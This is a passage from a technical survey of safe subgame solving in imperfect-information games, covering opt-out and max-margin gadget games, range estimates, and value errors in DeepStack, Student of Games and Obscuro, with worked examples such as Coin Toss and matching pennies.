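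Unsafe solving has no free deals, so it has no tolerance. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Matching Pennies in which the agent earns 1 for matching Heads, 2 for matching Tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, the opponent chooses Heads two thirds of the time. Every reply then earns the agent 2/3, so a solver that assumes this range may return any of them. If even a tenth of the deals are free, with opt-out values taken from the equilibrium, the only solution is the correct strategy, in which the agent chooses Heads two thirds of the time.

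Kubíček and colleagues tested unsafe solving in three small games, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. It did well with poor blueprints, but its performance got worse as the blueprints improved. An agent that re-solves well at every step is in effect using a good blueprint, so it has the most to gain from keeping some deals free.

When DeepStack acts second, the defense fails even if every earlier solve was exact, because the estimate leaves out the opponent's first action in the new round. In the earlier flop example, this makes the seven-six of hearts three times too likely relative to the pair of eights. The agent can profit against such a range in ways that no safe strategy allows, and the bound multiplies that false profit by nine, so the conservative mixture was the right choice here.

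DeepStack's solves were also not exact, which weakens the defense when it acts first. Its pre-flop re-solve takes the values at the start of the flop from one neural network, while its flop re-solve takes the values at the start of the next round from another. The flop network's average Huber loss, the error measure used in training, was 0.034 of the pot on situations outside its training set. Where the two networks disagree, the new solve may find a profit against the estimated range even though the old values rule one out. If that profit is 1% of the pot, the bound allows an average loss of 9% of the pot. Moravčík and colleagues give no results for the aggressive mixture alone, so how much this happened in play is unknown. Since it is hard to know how well the estimate fits, a weight of 0.9 seems too high even for an agent that acts first. At 0.5, the loss limit would have equaled the gain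 instead of being nine times as large, and the tolerance in Coin Toss would have been nine times as wide.

### The range mixing in Student of Games

The program Student of Games plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose position is usually hidden. It mixes ranges in every re-solve where a previous search is available. In the gadget game, the opponent's entry decisions produce a range *r*. *Student of Games* replaces it with

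α*r* + (1 − α)*r*prev

where *r*prev is the opponent's range from the previous search. The paper attributes the formula to DeepStack, but the weight is the other way round. In DeepStack, *b* is the weight on the estimate, while α is the weight on the range the opponent chooses, so the weight on the estimate is 1 − α.

It is unclear from the printed formula whether the program first rescales *r(I)* = *e(I)*/*n* to add up to 1. If it doesn't, the formula gives exactly the range inside the subgame under the aggressive mixture, with *b* = 1 − α. If it does, the opponent can shift the range somewhat more, because its own part of the range keeps the full weight α however rarely it enters the subgame. With a weight of 0.8 on the 60% estimate, for example, the opponent can lower the share of Heads in Coin Toss to 48% with rescaling, but only to 53% without it.

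The first preprint, from 2021, when the program was called Player of Games, used a weight of α = 0.2, and the version published in 2023 used α = 0.5. The next table converts all the weights to DeepStack's convention, assuming no rescaling.

| Program | Weight as printed | Weight on the estimate | Limit on loss, as a multiple of the gain | Coin Toss with an estimate of 60% Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
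| DeepStack, acting first | *b* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | always Heads |
| *Student of Games*, 2021 preprint | α = 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | always Heads |
| *Student of Games*, published version | α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Heads 75%, Tails 25% |

The preprint's setting puts a weight of 0.2 on the estimate, which is safe in Coin Toss. Misreading α as the weight on the estimate would make that weight 0.8, which is not safe in that game.

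The preprint says that such mixing "has been proven to be sound" and cites the DeepStack paper, but that paper claims the guarantee only for the conservative option, where the opponent can opt out with every hand. The published version drops the sentence and proves a bound on exploitability, which rises in proportion to the number of re-solves and shrinks with better value estimates and more iterations. But the proof starts from the value of a gadget game in which the opponent may always opt out, so it doesn't cover a search that forces half of the range. Exact solutions of the mixed game are safe when the estimated range fits the opt-out values, as in the argument for DeepStack. Otherwise, the limit in the table applies.

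Student of Games is better placed than DeepStack to meet that condition. If the previous search tree doesn't contain the current public state, the program starts the new search from the closest earlier state in that tree and adds a single branch from there to the current state. The range and the opt-out values at the starting point therefore come from the same search, and any opponent actions after that point are part of the new game, where the solver can account for them. This is true of DeepStack only when it acts first.

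One weakness is that the program's search tree grows during the search. A state added late goes through few CFR iterations, so the opponent's strategy leading to it, and therefore the estimated range, may still be far from settled. Giving such a range a weight of 0.5 is less risky than giving it 0.8, which may be why the designers lowered the setting, but neither version gives a reason.

Both versions report better performance with the mixing, but neither includes an ablation, a test of the program with and without it, or results for different values of α. The closest thing to a worst-case test is the preprint's measurement of the whole program's exploitability in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. To account for randomness in the search, the program's designers ran it at every public state with 50 random seeds and computed the exploitability of each resulting strategy. Exploitability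 fell with more training and with more search. So the mixing does not do large damage in games of that size, at least when the estimate comes from the program's own well-trained search. The experiment can't show whether exploitability would have been lower without the mixing.

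## Using the estimate to choose among equally safe strategies

An agent can also use its estimate of the opponent's range only to break ties. As in Coin Toss, a gadget game can have many solutions, some much more exploitable than others in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues propose choosing among them using the opponent's range under the blueprint. This keeps the safety guarantee, because every candidate is already safe.

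### Why a gadget game has so many solutions

The example is matching pennies with an extra action. The opponent secretly picks Heads or Tails, then the agent picks Heads, Tails or Forfeit. The agent earns 1 for matching, 0 for not matching and −1 for forfeiting. At equilibrium both players pick Heads and Tails equally often, and the agent earns 0.5 on average. The blueprint picks Heads half the time and forfeits otherwise, so the opponent's values are BV(Heads) = 0 and BV(Tails) = 0.5. An opponent who always picks Tails earns 0.5 instead of the equilibrium −0.5, so the blueprint's exploitability is 1.

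With 0 and 0.5 as the opt-out values, every strategy that never forfeits is safe, because an opponent who enters can't earn more than 0 with either choice. The blueprint is a solution too. The gadget game therefore has all of these solutions:

| Heads / Tails / Forfeit | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 (blueprint) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 (max-margin) | 0.25 |
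| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (equilibrium) | 0 |

Once BV(*I*) has fallen to w(*I*), the opponent does at least as well by opting out, so lowering BV(*I*) further doesn't change the value of the gadget game. Solving the gadget game therefore doesn't favor the equilibrium strategy over one that forfeits half the time. But the opponent can't opt out for w(*I*) in the full game, so reducing BV(*I*) below w(*I*) matters there.

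Max-margin solving has only one solution here. If the agent never forfeits and picks Heads with probability *h*, the margins are *h* for Heads and 1.5 − *h* for Tails, which are equal at *h* = 3/4. This strategy is not optimal because it improves on the blueprint by the same amount against both choices, and the blueprint was already better against Heads.

### Letting the opponent make small errors

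Game theorists have long dealt with such ties by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, so a strategy has to be sensible even at points that perfect play never reaches. The usual methods give every action in the game a tiny minimum probability, which often makes the computation numerically unstable. Kubíček and colleagues need the minimum only at the opponent's opt-out decision, because that decision is the only part of the gadget game that isn't in the real game.

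They define a gadget game sequential equilibrium using a prior that gives each option at the opt-out decision a positive probability. The opponent must choose each option with a probability of at least ε times its prior, and the equilibrium is the limit of the solutions as ε shrinks to zero. In max-margin solving, the same rule applies to the opponent's choice of a hand.

In their preferred prior, each hand's probability of entering is proportional to the probability that the blueprint's opponent would choose the actions leading to this subgame with that hand, subject to a floor of 0.001. Under this prior, an opponent in Coin Toss who enters only by mistake has the blueprint's range of 60% Heads and 40% Tails.

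If est(*I*) is that range, the solver in effect minimizes

*V* + ε · Σ est(*I*) · BV(*I*)

where *V* is again what a best-responding opponent earns on average in the gadget game. The added sum is the opponent's average result if the estimate is right. For small enough ε, it affects only the choice among strategies that already minimize *V*.

The standard linear program for two-player zero-sum games already has a variable for the value of each of the opponent's information sets, so only the objective has to change. Kubíček and colleagues add ε times the prior-weighted values to it. They then check whether the solution is still optimal with ε set to zero. If it isn't, they reduce ε and solve again. In Coin Toss, any ε below 2.5 works.

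In CFR, the solver computes each entry probability *e(I)* from the regrets as usual but passes a slightly different probability into the subgame:

(1 − ε) · *e(I)* + ε · prior(*I*)

Kubíček and colleagues also convert the regrets, but this only multiplies them all by 1 − ε, which doesn't change the choices CFR makes. (The matrix they print for the two conversions works only with a uniform prior. The formula above is what it has to produce for any other.)

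CFR runs with a fixed ε, so it has no step like the linear program's check. The resulting range inside the subgame has the same form as in the aggressive mixture, with ε in place of *b*, so the same bound on the loss applies. With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most about a thousandth of what the agent gains against the estimated range by leaving the safe strategies, compared with nine times that gain at DeepStack's *b* = 0.9.

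### How much depends on the prior

Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every solution of a gadget game, some refined solution limits each opponent hand to the same value or less, so the refinement excludes nothing useful. But which refined solution the solver finds depends on the prior, and the theorem doesn't establish that the blueprint supplies a good one.

Using the estimate this way can go wrong in Coin Toss. With opt-out values of 0 and 0.5, the opponent opts out at equilibrium whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the choice among strategies that don't forfeit value depends only on the prior.

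| Method | Heads / Tails | Exploitability | Agent's average against an opponent who follows the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint prior (60% Heads) | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Uniform prior | from 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4, 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Any prior below 50% Heads | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Max-margin | 5/8, 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| Unsafe solving | 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Re-solving with the blueprint prior earns as much as any safe strategy can against an opponent who follows the blueprint, but it doesn't reduce exploitability. In the blueprint, the opponent usually plays a Heads coin, although selling it would earn more. A prior based on the opponent's best response to the blueprint would put all its weight on Tails and halve the exploitability. Kubíček and colleagues didn't test such a prior. It would be a reasonable choice when the agent's worst case matters most, although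 the opponent's best response can change once the agent changes its strategy.

In the game with Forfeit, the agent always picks the more likely side under either uneven prior. Its exploitability is then 0.5, better than the blueprint's 1 but worse than max-margin's 0.25. The refinement reliably removes the forfeits, but it can't determine how the agent should mix Heads and Tails.

A prior can't help if the opt-out values allow only one solution. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The opponent's best-response values are then 0 with rock, 1 with paper and −1 with scissors. Only "always rock" holds scissors to −1, so both gadget games return the blueprint, which always loses to paper. To find the best continuation, the agent would have to model what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game. The full gadget does this with a trained value function, but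 it grows with the length of the game.

The prior also matters less when the opponent enters by choice. A hand that enters with probability 0.3 outweighs one that enters with probability 0.001, so the agent's strategy has to be correct against the hands that enter voluntarily, and the prior affects only the choices those hands leave open. In max-margin solving the opponent always has to choose some hand, so fewer choices depend on the prior.

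### Why opt-outs can do better than max-margin solving

Most researchers came to regard the max-margin method of Moravcik and colleagues as better than opt-outs. DeepStack nevertheless did better with opt-outs, and the usual explanation was that its opt-out values came from imperfect neural networks, so no strategy could meet them all. Kubíček and colleagues show that opt-outs can do better even when every value is exact.

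In one of their examples, chance picks one of three versions of matching pennies with equal probability. The agent can tell only whether the first version was picked, and the opponent can tell only whether the third was. In the third, the agent earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. The first is the same except that matching on Heads earns 2, and the second is the same except that matching on Tails earns 3.

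The blueprint always picks Tails in the first version and picks Heads a quarter of the time in the other two. Its exploitability is 2/3. The only equilibrium strategy always picks Heads in the first version and keeps the blueprint's quarter in the others. (The paper's appendix swaps the two probabilities for the first version, but these are the ones that produce the values it gives.)

Max-margin solving can't find this strategy. The agent can improve by at most 0.25 against an opponent who knows it is the third version, and only by picking Heads and Tails equally often. It can improve by much more against the opponent's other hand, so the smallest margin is largest when the agent mixes evenly in the last two versions. This gives up many chances to win 3 in the second version. Every max-margin solution has an exploitability of at least 1/18, or about 0.06.

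Both the equilibrium strategy and the blueprint solve the gadget game with opt-outs. Here the opponent makes no choice before the subgame, so the range estimated from the prior is exact, and minimizing the opponent's average result over that range selects the equilibrium strategy. With the same prior, max-margin solving stops at 1/18.

Max-margin solving can also have harmful ties. In a similar game from the same paper, the max-margin solutions include both the equilibrium strategy and a blueprint with an exploitability of 4/9. Breaking the tie with any prior that gives weight to both of the opponent's hands leads to the equilibrium strategy.

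### Comparison with the conservative mixture

If some strategy can meet all the opt-out values, the conservative mixture speeds up the solver but doesn't break ties. In Coin Toss, a solver with a 59/41 deal can return the blueprint, including its forfeits, but a solver with the blueprint prior can't.

Kubíček and colleagues contrast their method with the warm start they attribute to DeepStack. The contrast also holds for the conservative mixture in DeepStack's supplement. The aggressive mixture does break ties, but at *b* = 0.9 it can also lead the agent to choose an unsafe strategy.

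An agent could combine the two ideas by dealing hands from the conservative mixture to speed up the solver and giving every hand the same small minimum probability of entering. The deal already reflects the estimate, so the prior doesn't have to. Nobody has reported testing this combination.

### Experiments in small games

Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement in Goofspiel with five cards, Leduc hold'em, and Liar's Dice with one four-sided die per player. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more by drawing a random strategy at every information set. They then solved every subgame at a chosen point (after the public card in Leduc hold'em). They ran each gadget game with no prior, a uniform prior and the blueprint prior, and compared the results with unsafe solving and with the best possible continuation. Each solve used 5,000 iterations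 of CFR with CFR+ updates and ε = 0.001.

Adding a prior never increased exploitability and often reduced it, by more than 50% in the best cases. The gains were larger with opt-outs than with max-margin solving. Without a prior, max-margin solving did better than opt-outs in many cases, as it had in Brown and Sandholm's poker tests, but opt-outs did better in Leduc hold'em once a prior was added. Solving the same subgames by linear programming gave similar results.

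With opt-outs and the blueprint prior, exploitability was never higher than with unsafe solving, even for the poor blueprints, where unsafe solving had been hard to match. Safe solving had therefore lagged largely because it returned a bad solution from the many available, and the safety requirement itself did little to worsen performance.

The blueprint prior did no harm in the tests, but it can in other games. In Coin Toss, a solver without a prior might return the 50/50 strategy, while the blueprint prior leads to a strategy that is twice as exploitable. The tested blueprints may have suited the prior better than others would, because CFR trains both players together, so the opponent in a late CFR blueprint responds fairly well to the agent. An opponent strategy from a coarse abstraction might be a worse guide. The lack of harm with random blueprints is somewhat reassuring, because their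 opponents play badly.

The refinement needs more iterations to converge. For example, the opponent might enter with a hand half the time in one early iteration and afterward only by mistake, with probability 0.001. Undoing that iteration's effect on the agent's regrets can then take about 500 more iterations. Kubíček and colleagues found that stopping early still left the agent no worse off than without a prior.

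Kubíček and colleagues also tested solvers that looked only one move ahead, in Goofspiel with seven cards and Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player. Beyond that point, each player chose one of ten strategies for the rest of the game, and a trained network supplied the resulting values. The solvers re-solved at every decision with 3,000 iterations and a larger ε of 0.02, and they played each other using ten separately trained networks. The researchers ranked each method by its worst result against any opponent.

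Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel, where max-margin solving did poorly with every prior. In Liar's Dice the results were reversed. Only opt-outs with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both games. As Kubíček and colleagues acknowledge, a handful of rival solvers is a weak substitute for a best response, so these matches are better evidence of reliability than of exploitability.

### Fog of War chess: when the agent can't list every holding

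All of these methods need a list of every hand the opponent could hold. In Fog of War chess, the counterpart of a private hand is everything the opponent has seen and done so far. Obscuro lists all positions that fit its own observations, which average about 17,000 and can be far more numerous. The full subgame also contains the positions the opponent might consider possible in each of those, the positions Obscuro might consider possible in each of the opponent's, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show that nine such steps can connect two very different positions, each reached after two moves per side. They estimate that a full subgame can contain more than 10^18 positions.

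Obscuro keeps only the positions it considers possible and those the opponent might consider possible in any of them. Zhang and Sandholm call this knowledge-limited subgame solving. These are still too many to search, so Obscuro starts from the tree it built on its last move. If fewer than 256 of the currently possible positions are in the tree, it adds others at random. In each added position, it assumes that the opponent knows where every piece is.

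The gadget game then uses the conservative mixture with *b* = 0.5, but the uniform half covers only holdings in the tree. A position that Obscuro has just added gets its weight from this half, because the last search didn't include it. A holding that Obscuro left out of the tree has zero weight, so nothing limits what the opponent can gain with it.

Obscuro prepares both gadget games on the same tree, so it can move smoothly from opt-outs to max-margin solving as the highest entry probability falls to zero. Zhang and Sandholm want to avoid max-margin's pessimism when the opponent has surprised the program and the opt-out values are out of reach. But once the opponent opts out with every holding, the solutions are tied, and Obscuro breaks the tie without its estimate, because in max-margin solving the opponent picks the holding. The refinement of Kubíček and colleagues would use the estimate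 to break this tie, and they suggest trying it next in Fog of War chess and knowledge-limited solving.

The choice of gadget game also affects how Obscuro picks its move. With opt-outs, it always plays the most probable move. With max-margin solving, it may randomize among up to three moves, provided the solver has used each of them throughout the second half of its running time. Obscuro scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without these limits. That is a large gain, but no gadget game accounts for the advantage an opponent would have if they could predict the single move.

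### What leaving holdings out costs

Solving only part of the subgame loses the safety guarantee. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) proves this for an earlier version of the method, in which the agent re-solves only for its actual situation and assumes it would follow the blueprint in all others.

In their counterexample, the agent sees a random number from 1 to *N*, and the players then play matching pennies, which the opponent wins if the coins match. The blueprint picks Heads with probability 1/2 + 2/*N* regardless of the number. For *N* = 100 that is 52%, so an opponent who always picks Heads wins 0.04 on average at a stake of 1.

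Suppose the agent sees the number 17 and re-solves. It assumes that it would still pick Heads 52% of the time with the other 99 numbers, so it always picks Tails with 17 to bring the overall share as close to 50% as possible. It would do the same with every other number, because each re-solve tries to correct the whole error by itself. The agent therefore always picks Tails, and an opponent who always picks Tails wins 1 every time.

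Obscuro lets the agent's strategy change in the neighboring situations too. In this game, the solve would then include all *N* numbers, and the overcorrection would disappear, provided the solver returned the same solution whichever number the agent held. Obscuro scored 58.0% over 1,000 games against a version that kept the neighboring strategies fixed. In larger games, though, the solve still leaves out part of the subgame, and Zhang and Sandholm state that Obscuro's method isn't safe in the worst case either.

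The 2021 paper gives three ways to recover some protection for the earlier version:

- The agent can write each re-solved strategy into its blueprint permanently and use it only from the next game on. The exploitability of the blueprint then never rises.
- It can decide at random before play which situations it may re-solve, so that no two of them could occur with the same opponent holding. Elsewhere it follows the blueprint.
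- If the blueprint is exactly an equilibrium strategy, re-solving everywhere gives a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent's can exploit. An opponent who wants to exploit it has to play something that is itself exploitable.

None of these protects Obscuro. Zhang and Sandholm note that it is hard to say what safety would mean for Obscuro, because it has no strategy for the whole game, only the result of its last search. A stricter variant of knowledge-limited solving is safe, but they rejected it because it keeps the agent so close to its blueprint that it leaves little room for improvement.

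In practice the earlier version rarely did harm. Zhang and Sandholm gave the agent a deliberately weak blueprint that spread a quarter of its probability evenly over all actions at every decision, and then re-solved at every information set. The table shows five of their ten games, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

| Game | Blueprint's exploitability | After re-solving |
|---|---|---|
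| Goofspiel, four cards in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's Dice, one five-sided die each | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching pennies with 100 hidden states | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability rose only in the last game, which was designed as an illustration. These solves were exact and used every position the method calls for, so they don't measure how much Obscuro's random sampling weakens its play. Obscuro's wins over strong players are the main evidence that this weakness is tolerable against people, who have had little time to search for the holdings it neglects.

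### Replacing the solver with reinforcement learning

Obscuro still has to store every position it might be in. In their paper on test-time reinforcement learning, Kubicek and colleagues avoid this by not building the gadget game. They start from a neural network trained by self-play and keep training a copy of it during the match, on games that begin at the current public state.

Each training step works as follows:

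1. A second network generates a possible starting state, action by action.
2. The current network plays the game to the end from there.
3. A small temporary network, which stands for the opponent at the opt-out decision, compares the result of entering with the opt-out value and adjusts its entry probability.
4. The main network learns from the game, with the size of the update multiplied by that entry probability.

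The multiplication in the last step replaces the opponent's range, so a hand with which the opponent usually opts out hardly changes the agent's strategy. Because the gadget game's deal ignores the opponent's earlier choices, Kubicek and colleagues weight the training data for the state generator to cancel the opponent's strategy. The method thus uses no estimate of the opponent's range. Kubicek and colleagues chose opt-outs over max-margin solving because a temporary network can easily learn a choice between two options, whereas a max-margin opponent would have to choose among all its possible hands, whose number isn't known in advance.

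Their training algorithm, regularized Nash dynamics, penalizes each player for moving away from a reference strategy, which keeps every action's probability above zero. The opponent therefore enters with every hand with some probability, however small. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that this acts like the small errors in the refinement and partly explains why opt-outs did better than unsafe solving with weak blueprints in their tests.

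The penalty offers a different kind of protection if the reference strategy stays fixed at the blueprint. Suppose the exploitability of the blueprint, counting both players, is δ, the weight of the penalty is η, and no payoff is larger than *R*. Solving the whole game with the penalty then gives an exploitability of at most

δ + *R* · √(4δ/η)

With η = 0.2, as in their experiments, δ = 0.02 and *R* = 1, the bound is 0.65. This is a weak guarantee in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the worst possible strategy loses 1. The bound would fall to 0.1 only if the blueprint's exploitability were about 0.0005. It also applies only to solving the whole game, and an unsafe solve of one subgame can exceed it.

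The experiments were more encouraging. In rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies, Kubicek and colleagues started from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02 and solved the second player's decision. With a fixed reference strategy, unsafe solving stayed close to the blueprint. When the reference strategy changed during training, unsafe solving drifted toward an exploitable best response. With opt-outs, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network starts out random, then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

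They also re-solved every decision in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, with 2, 5 or 10 seconds per decision. Every method improved the weak blueprints, and opt-outs improved them most. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, opt-outs made the agent slightly more exploitable. The guarantee holds only if the solver has converged, and here errors in the opt-out values, the generated states and the sampled games accumulate across re-solves.

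In full-size games such as Battleship on a 10 × 10 board, nobody can compute exploitability, so researchers measured results against the blueprint, which got the same extra time for ordinary training. Test-time training won over 80% of games in Battleship. Unsafe solving often did better than opt-outs in these matches, possibly because multiplying the updates by the entry probability makes the network learn more slowly. The opponent was a network trained in the same way from a different random start, so the range that unsafe solving assumed was probably close to the truth. These matches don't test opt-outs against the kind of opponent they are meant for, one who deliberately enters the subgame with different hands.

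## Setting the opt-out values when they are estimates too

A gadget game needs no estimate of the opponent's range, but it needs a value for every hand the opponent could hold, and in a large game those values are estimates too. Computing exact best-response values to a blueprint requires searching the whole game, which isn't feasible in no-limit hold'em. An agent that re-solves several times in a hand takes the values from its last solution, which is approximate. Errors in the values weaken the guarantee, but less abruptly than errors in a range. In Coin Toss, unsafe solving switches from always guessing Heads to always guessing Tails when the estimated probability of Heads falls from 51% to 49%. The loss from wrong opt-out values can't exceed their average error.

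### Values that are too high or too low

The Coin Toss blueprint has best-response values of 0 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails. Suppose the agent overestimates the Tails value as 0.8. Guessing Heads 90% of the time and Tails 10% now solves the gadget game, because it limits the opponent's value for Tails to 0.8. A best-responding opponent sells Heads for 0.5, plays Tails for 0.8 and averages 0.65, which is 0.15 more than against the blueprint.

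Values that are too low cause a different problem: no strategy can meet them all, so some hand must earn more than its opt-out value. Suppose the agent uses the correct value for Tails but −1 instead of 0 for Heads. With a uniform deal, the solver rates two strategies equally: guessing Heads 75% of the time, which puts all the excess on Heads, and always guessing Heads, which puts it all on Tails. If the deal favors Heads even slightly, the solver always guesses Heads. It then no longer defends against Tails and is exploitable for 0.75, the same as under unsafe solving.

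Moravčík and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately in the DeepStack supplement. Let BV(*I*) be the best-response value against the agent's previous strategy and BV′(*I*) the value against a new one. With each hand weighted by its probability *q(I)* in the deal, the terms are

over = Σ *q(I)* · max(w(*I*) − BV(*I*), 0)

under = the smallest possible Σ *q(I)* · max(BV′(*I*) − w(*I*), 0)

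where "smallest possible" means over all the agent's strategies in the subgame. (The supplement calls these EXP and *U*, and folds the weights into the values.) The first term measures how much extra the opt-out values let the opponent earn. The second measures how far even the best strategy falls short of meeting them. If the solver stops within *e* of the minimum, exploitability rises by at most

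*k* · (over + under + *e*)

where *k* is the probability that the deal and the agent's own choices lead to the subgame. Using 0.8 for Tails gives an over term of ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 and no under term. Using −1 for Heads gives an under term of ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and no over term. Both match the increases in exploitability worked out above.

The two terms together never exceed the average error in the opt-out values, because the agent could always keep its previous strategy, and that strategy misses each value only by the amount that value is too low.

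An overestimate can also be harmless. If the agent uses 0.5 for Heads instead of 0, the over term is 0.25, but the opponent gains nothing because they can already get 0.5 by selling a Heads coin.

### How the errors add up over a hand

Recall the bound that Moravčík and colleagues give for DeepStack's exploitability after one initial solve and *d* re-solves, with *T* iterations of CFR each:

(*d* + 1) · *c*₁/√*T* + (2*d* + 1) · *c*₂ε

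Here ε is the error of the neural network that supplies values at the edge of each search. It is the total error over the opponent's hands, measured against the nearest exact equilibrium of the subgame that begins there. The constant *c*₁ is the spread of payoffs, times the number of information sets in the search, times the square root of the number of actions. The constant *c*₂ is the number of subgames at the edge. (The supplement writes *k* and *j* for the two constants.)

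The first solve and each of the *d* re-solves leave a solver error of up to *c*₁/√*T* and a network error of up to *c*₂ε, so there are *d* + 1 of each. Each re-solve also starts from opt-out values that may be off by ε, which the proof rounds up to *c*₂ε.

The formula is far too loose to predict results in hold'em. DeepStack's searches contain about 10 million decision points and run for 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, so the first term alone is many times larger than the most a player can lose. But the formula still shows that more iterations reduce only the first term, so extra computing time during play won't make up for an inaccurate network.

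Leaving out bet sizes adds another error that the theorem doesn't cover. Moravčík and colleagues measured it on 100 random river situations against a reference solution with nine bet sizes and 4,000 iterations. With nine sizes and 1,000 iterations, the values were off by a total of 18.1 thousandths of a big blind. With only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, the error was 25.5, although the game was about a ninth of the size. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a bet of twice the pot raised the error to 64.8. A small set of bets can therefore give good opt-out values, but their accuracy depends heavily on which bets are included.

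*Student of Games* objects to the way this theorem measures the network's error. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent picks heads 50.1% of the time and tails 49.9%. The agent's exact best reply always makes the same choice, which gives the opponent −1 for heads and 1 for tails. A network that returns 0 for both is off by 1 on each side, for a total error of 2. But a 50/50 reply produces exactly those zeros and earns the agent only 0.002 less than the best reply. If the opponent's range moves to 49.9% heads, the exact values swap signs, so any network with smooth outputs must have a large error by this measure near 50%.

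The paper's alternative compares the network with a nearly optimal strategy instead of an exactly optimal one. It uses two numbers: how much a player could gain by deviating from that strategy, and how far the network's values are from the strategy's values. In the example, these are 0.002 and 0, respectively.

### Best-response values or self-play values

DeepStack uses self-play values as its opt-out values, meaning the average each opponent hand earned while the solver played the game against itself. Its theorem assumes best-response values instead. Self-play values are usually a little lower, because the opponent's strategy in the solver is slightly worse than a best response.

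Coin Toss shows how lower opt-out values can limit exploitability. If the agent carries the opponent's values forward from before the choice between Sell and Play, as DeepStack does, the best-response values are 0.5 with either face, and they allow strategies that are exploitable for as much as 0.5. An opponent who follows the blueprint earns only 0.125 with Heads and 0 with Tails. If the agent uses these as the opt-out values, it must guess Heads between 43.75% and 50% of the time, and its exploitability is between 0.19 and 0.25.

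This works only because some strategy can meet the lower values. If those values had added up to less than 0, the solver would have had to miss the value for one of the faces.

In early tests on smaller games, Moravčík and colleagues found that self-play values generally gave less exploitable strategies and better results against other programs. They suggest that inexact solving gives the opponent a little extra value at every step, and that the slightly low self-play values offset this. Lower values can set goals that the next solve can't reach, which increases the under term. In poker-like games they found that this optimism was usually justified, but they had no proof that the method was sound.

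*Student of Games* later supplied one, because a program that uses a value network can't compute exact best-response values to its own strategy anyway. A self-play value can be too low only by as much as the opponent could have gained by deviating in that subgame. It can be too high only to the extent that the agent's own strategy was flawed. CFR drives both quantities toward zero. The proof needs the first one to be small for every opponent hand, including hands that the solver's opponent never brings to the subgame, and an arbitrary near-equilibrium doesn't ensure this. After *d* re-solves, the exploitability is at most

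(5*d* + 2) · [*F*(δ + ξ) + *N* · *R* · √(*A*/*T*)]

δ and ξ are the two measures of network error from the matching pennies example. *F* is the total number of public states at the edges of the searches, *N* the largest number of information sets inside one search, *R* the largest difference in value between two strategies, and *A* the largest number of actions. This bound also grows linearly with the number of re-solves. It assumes that the search tree only grows during a solve.

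Obscuro uses self-play values as its opt-out values for stability. Zhang and Sandholm explain that Obscuro's strategy may be inaccurate late in the search tree, so a best response to it may be a poor measure of how good the strategy is higher up. Kubicek and colleagues' test-time training also takes its opt-out values from a network's estimate of the opponent's value when both players follow the blueprint. Li and Huang's multiplayer gadget game uses the blueprint's value too.

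### Estimating the values of a better strategy

Both kinds of value describe a strategy the agent already has. If that strategy is poor, the opponent's opt-out values are high, so the agent can meet them without improving much. Brown and Sandholm instead aim for the values of the best strategy the agent could reach by changing only the subgames it re-solves. With those values as opt-outs, safe solving would produce a strategy no more exploitable than this best strategy, although the agent never learns what the best strategy is. In Coin Toss, the target values are 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails, and only the equilibrium strategy meets them.

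The agent can't know the opt-out values exactly, but a crude solution may estimate them well. Brown and Sandholm give an example from flop hold'em, a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the betting on the flop. At equilibrium, one of the two seats wins about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An abstraction with 0.02% of the game's size produced strategies that lose 112 thousandths in one seat and 21 in the other against best responses, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 thousandths. To estimate the value of each hand, Brown and Sandholm compute the opponent's best response within the abstraction, which takes much less computation than a best response in the full game.

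Their Theorem 2 limits the damage from errors in the estimates. Let Δ be the largest error in any hand's opt-out value, and suppose the agent uses max-margin solving in a game where all actions are public. The result is then at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy the agent could have reached. (The statement of the theorem defines Δ by best-response values to the blueprint, but the proof uses the estimates.) The argument has two steps:

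1. The best reachable strategy misses no opt-out value by more than Δ. Max-margin solving could have chosen it, so the solver's own strategy misses none by more than Δ either.
2. Each opt-out value is itself at most Δ above the true one. The opponent therefore earns at most 2Δ too much with any hand.

In Coin Toss, if both estimates are off by up to 0.1, max-margin solving guesses Heads between 20% and 30% of the time. Its exploitability is at most 0.05, well below the theorem's bound of 0.2.

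This guarantee doesn't compare the result with the blueprint, so re-solving with bad estimates can make a good blueprint worse. Brown and Sandholm mention that an agent could keep the old guarantee by adding the blueprint's best-response values as further limits. But these limits can rule out the equilibrium strategy, as they do in Coin Toss by requiring the agent to guess Heads at least half the time.

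Although the theorem is about max-margin solving, Brown and Sandholm report that opt-outs generally do far better with estimated values. This is probably because max-margin solving lets the opponent pick the hand. If one value out of a thousand is much too low, the opponent picks that hand and the agent adjusts its whole strategy to it. With opt-outs, that hand counts only as often as the gadget game deals it.

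### Treating each value as uncertain

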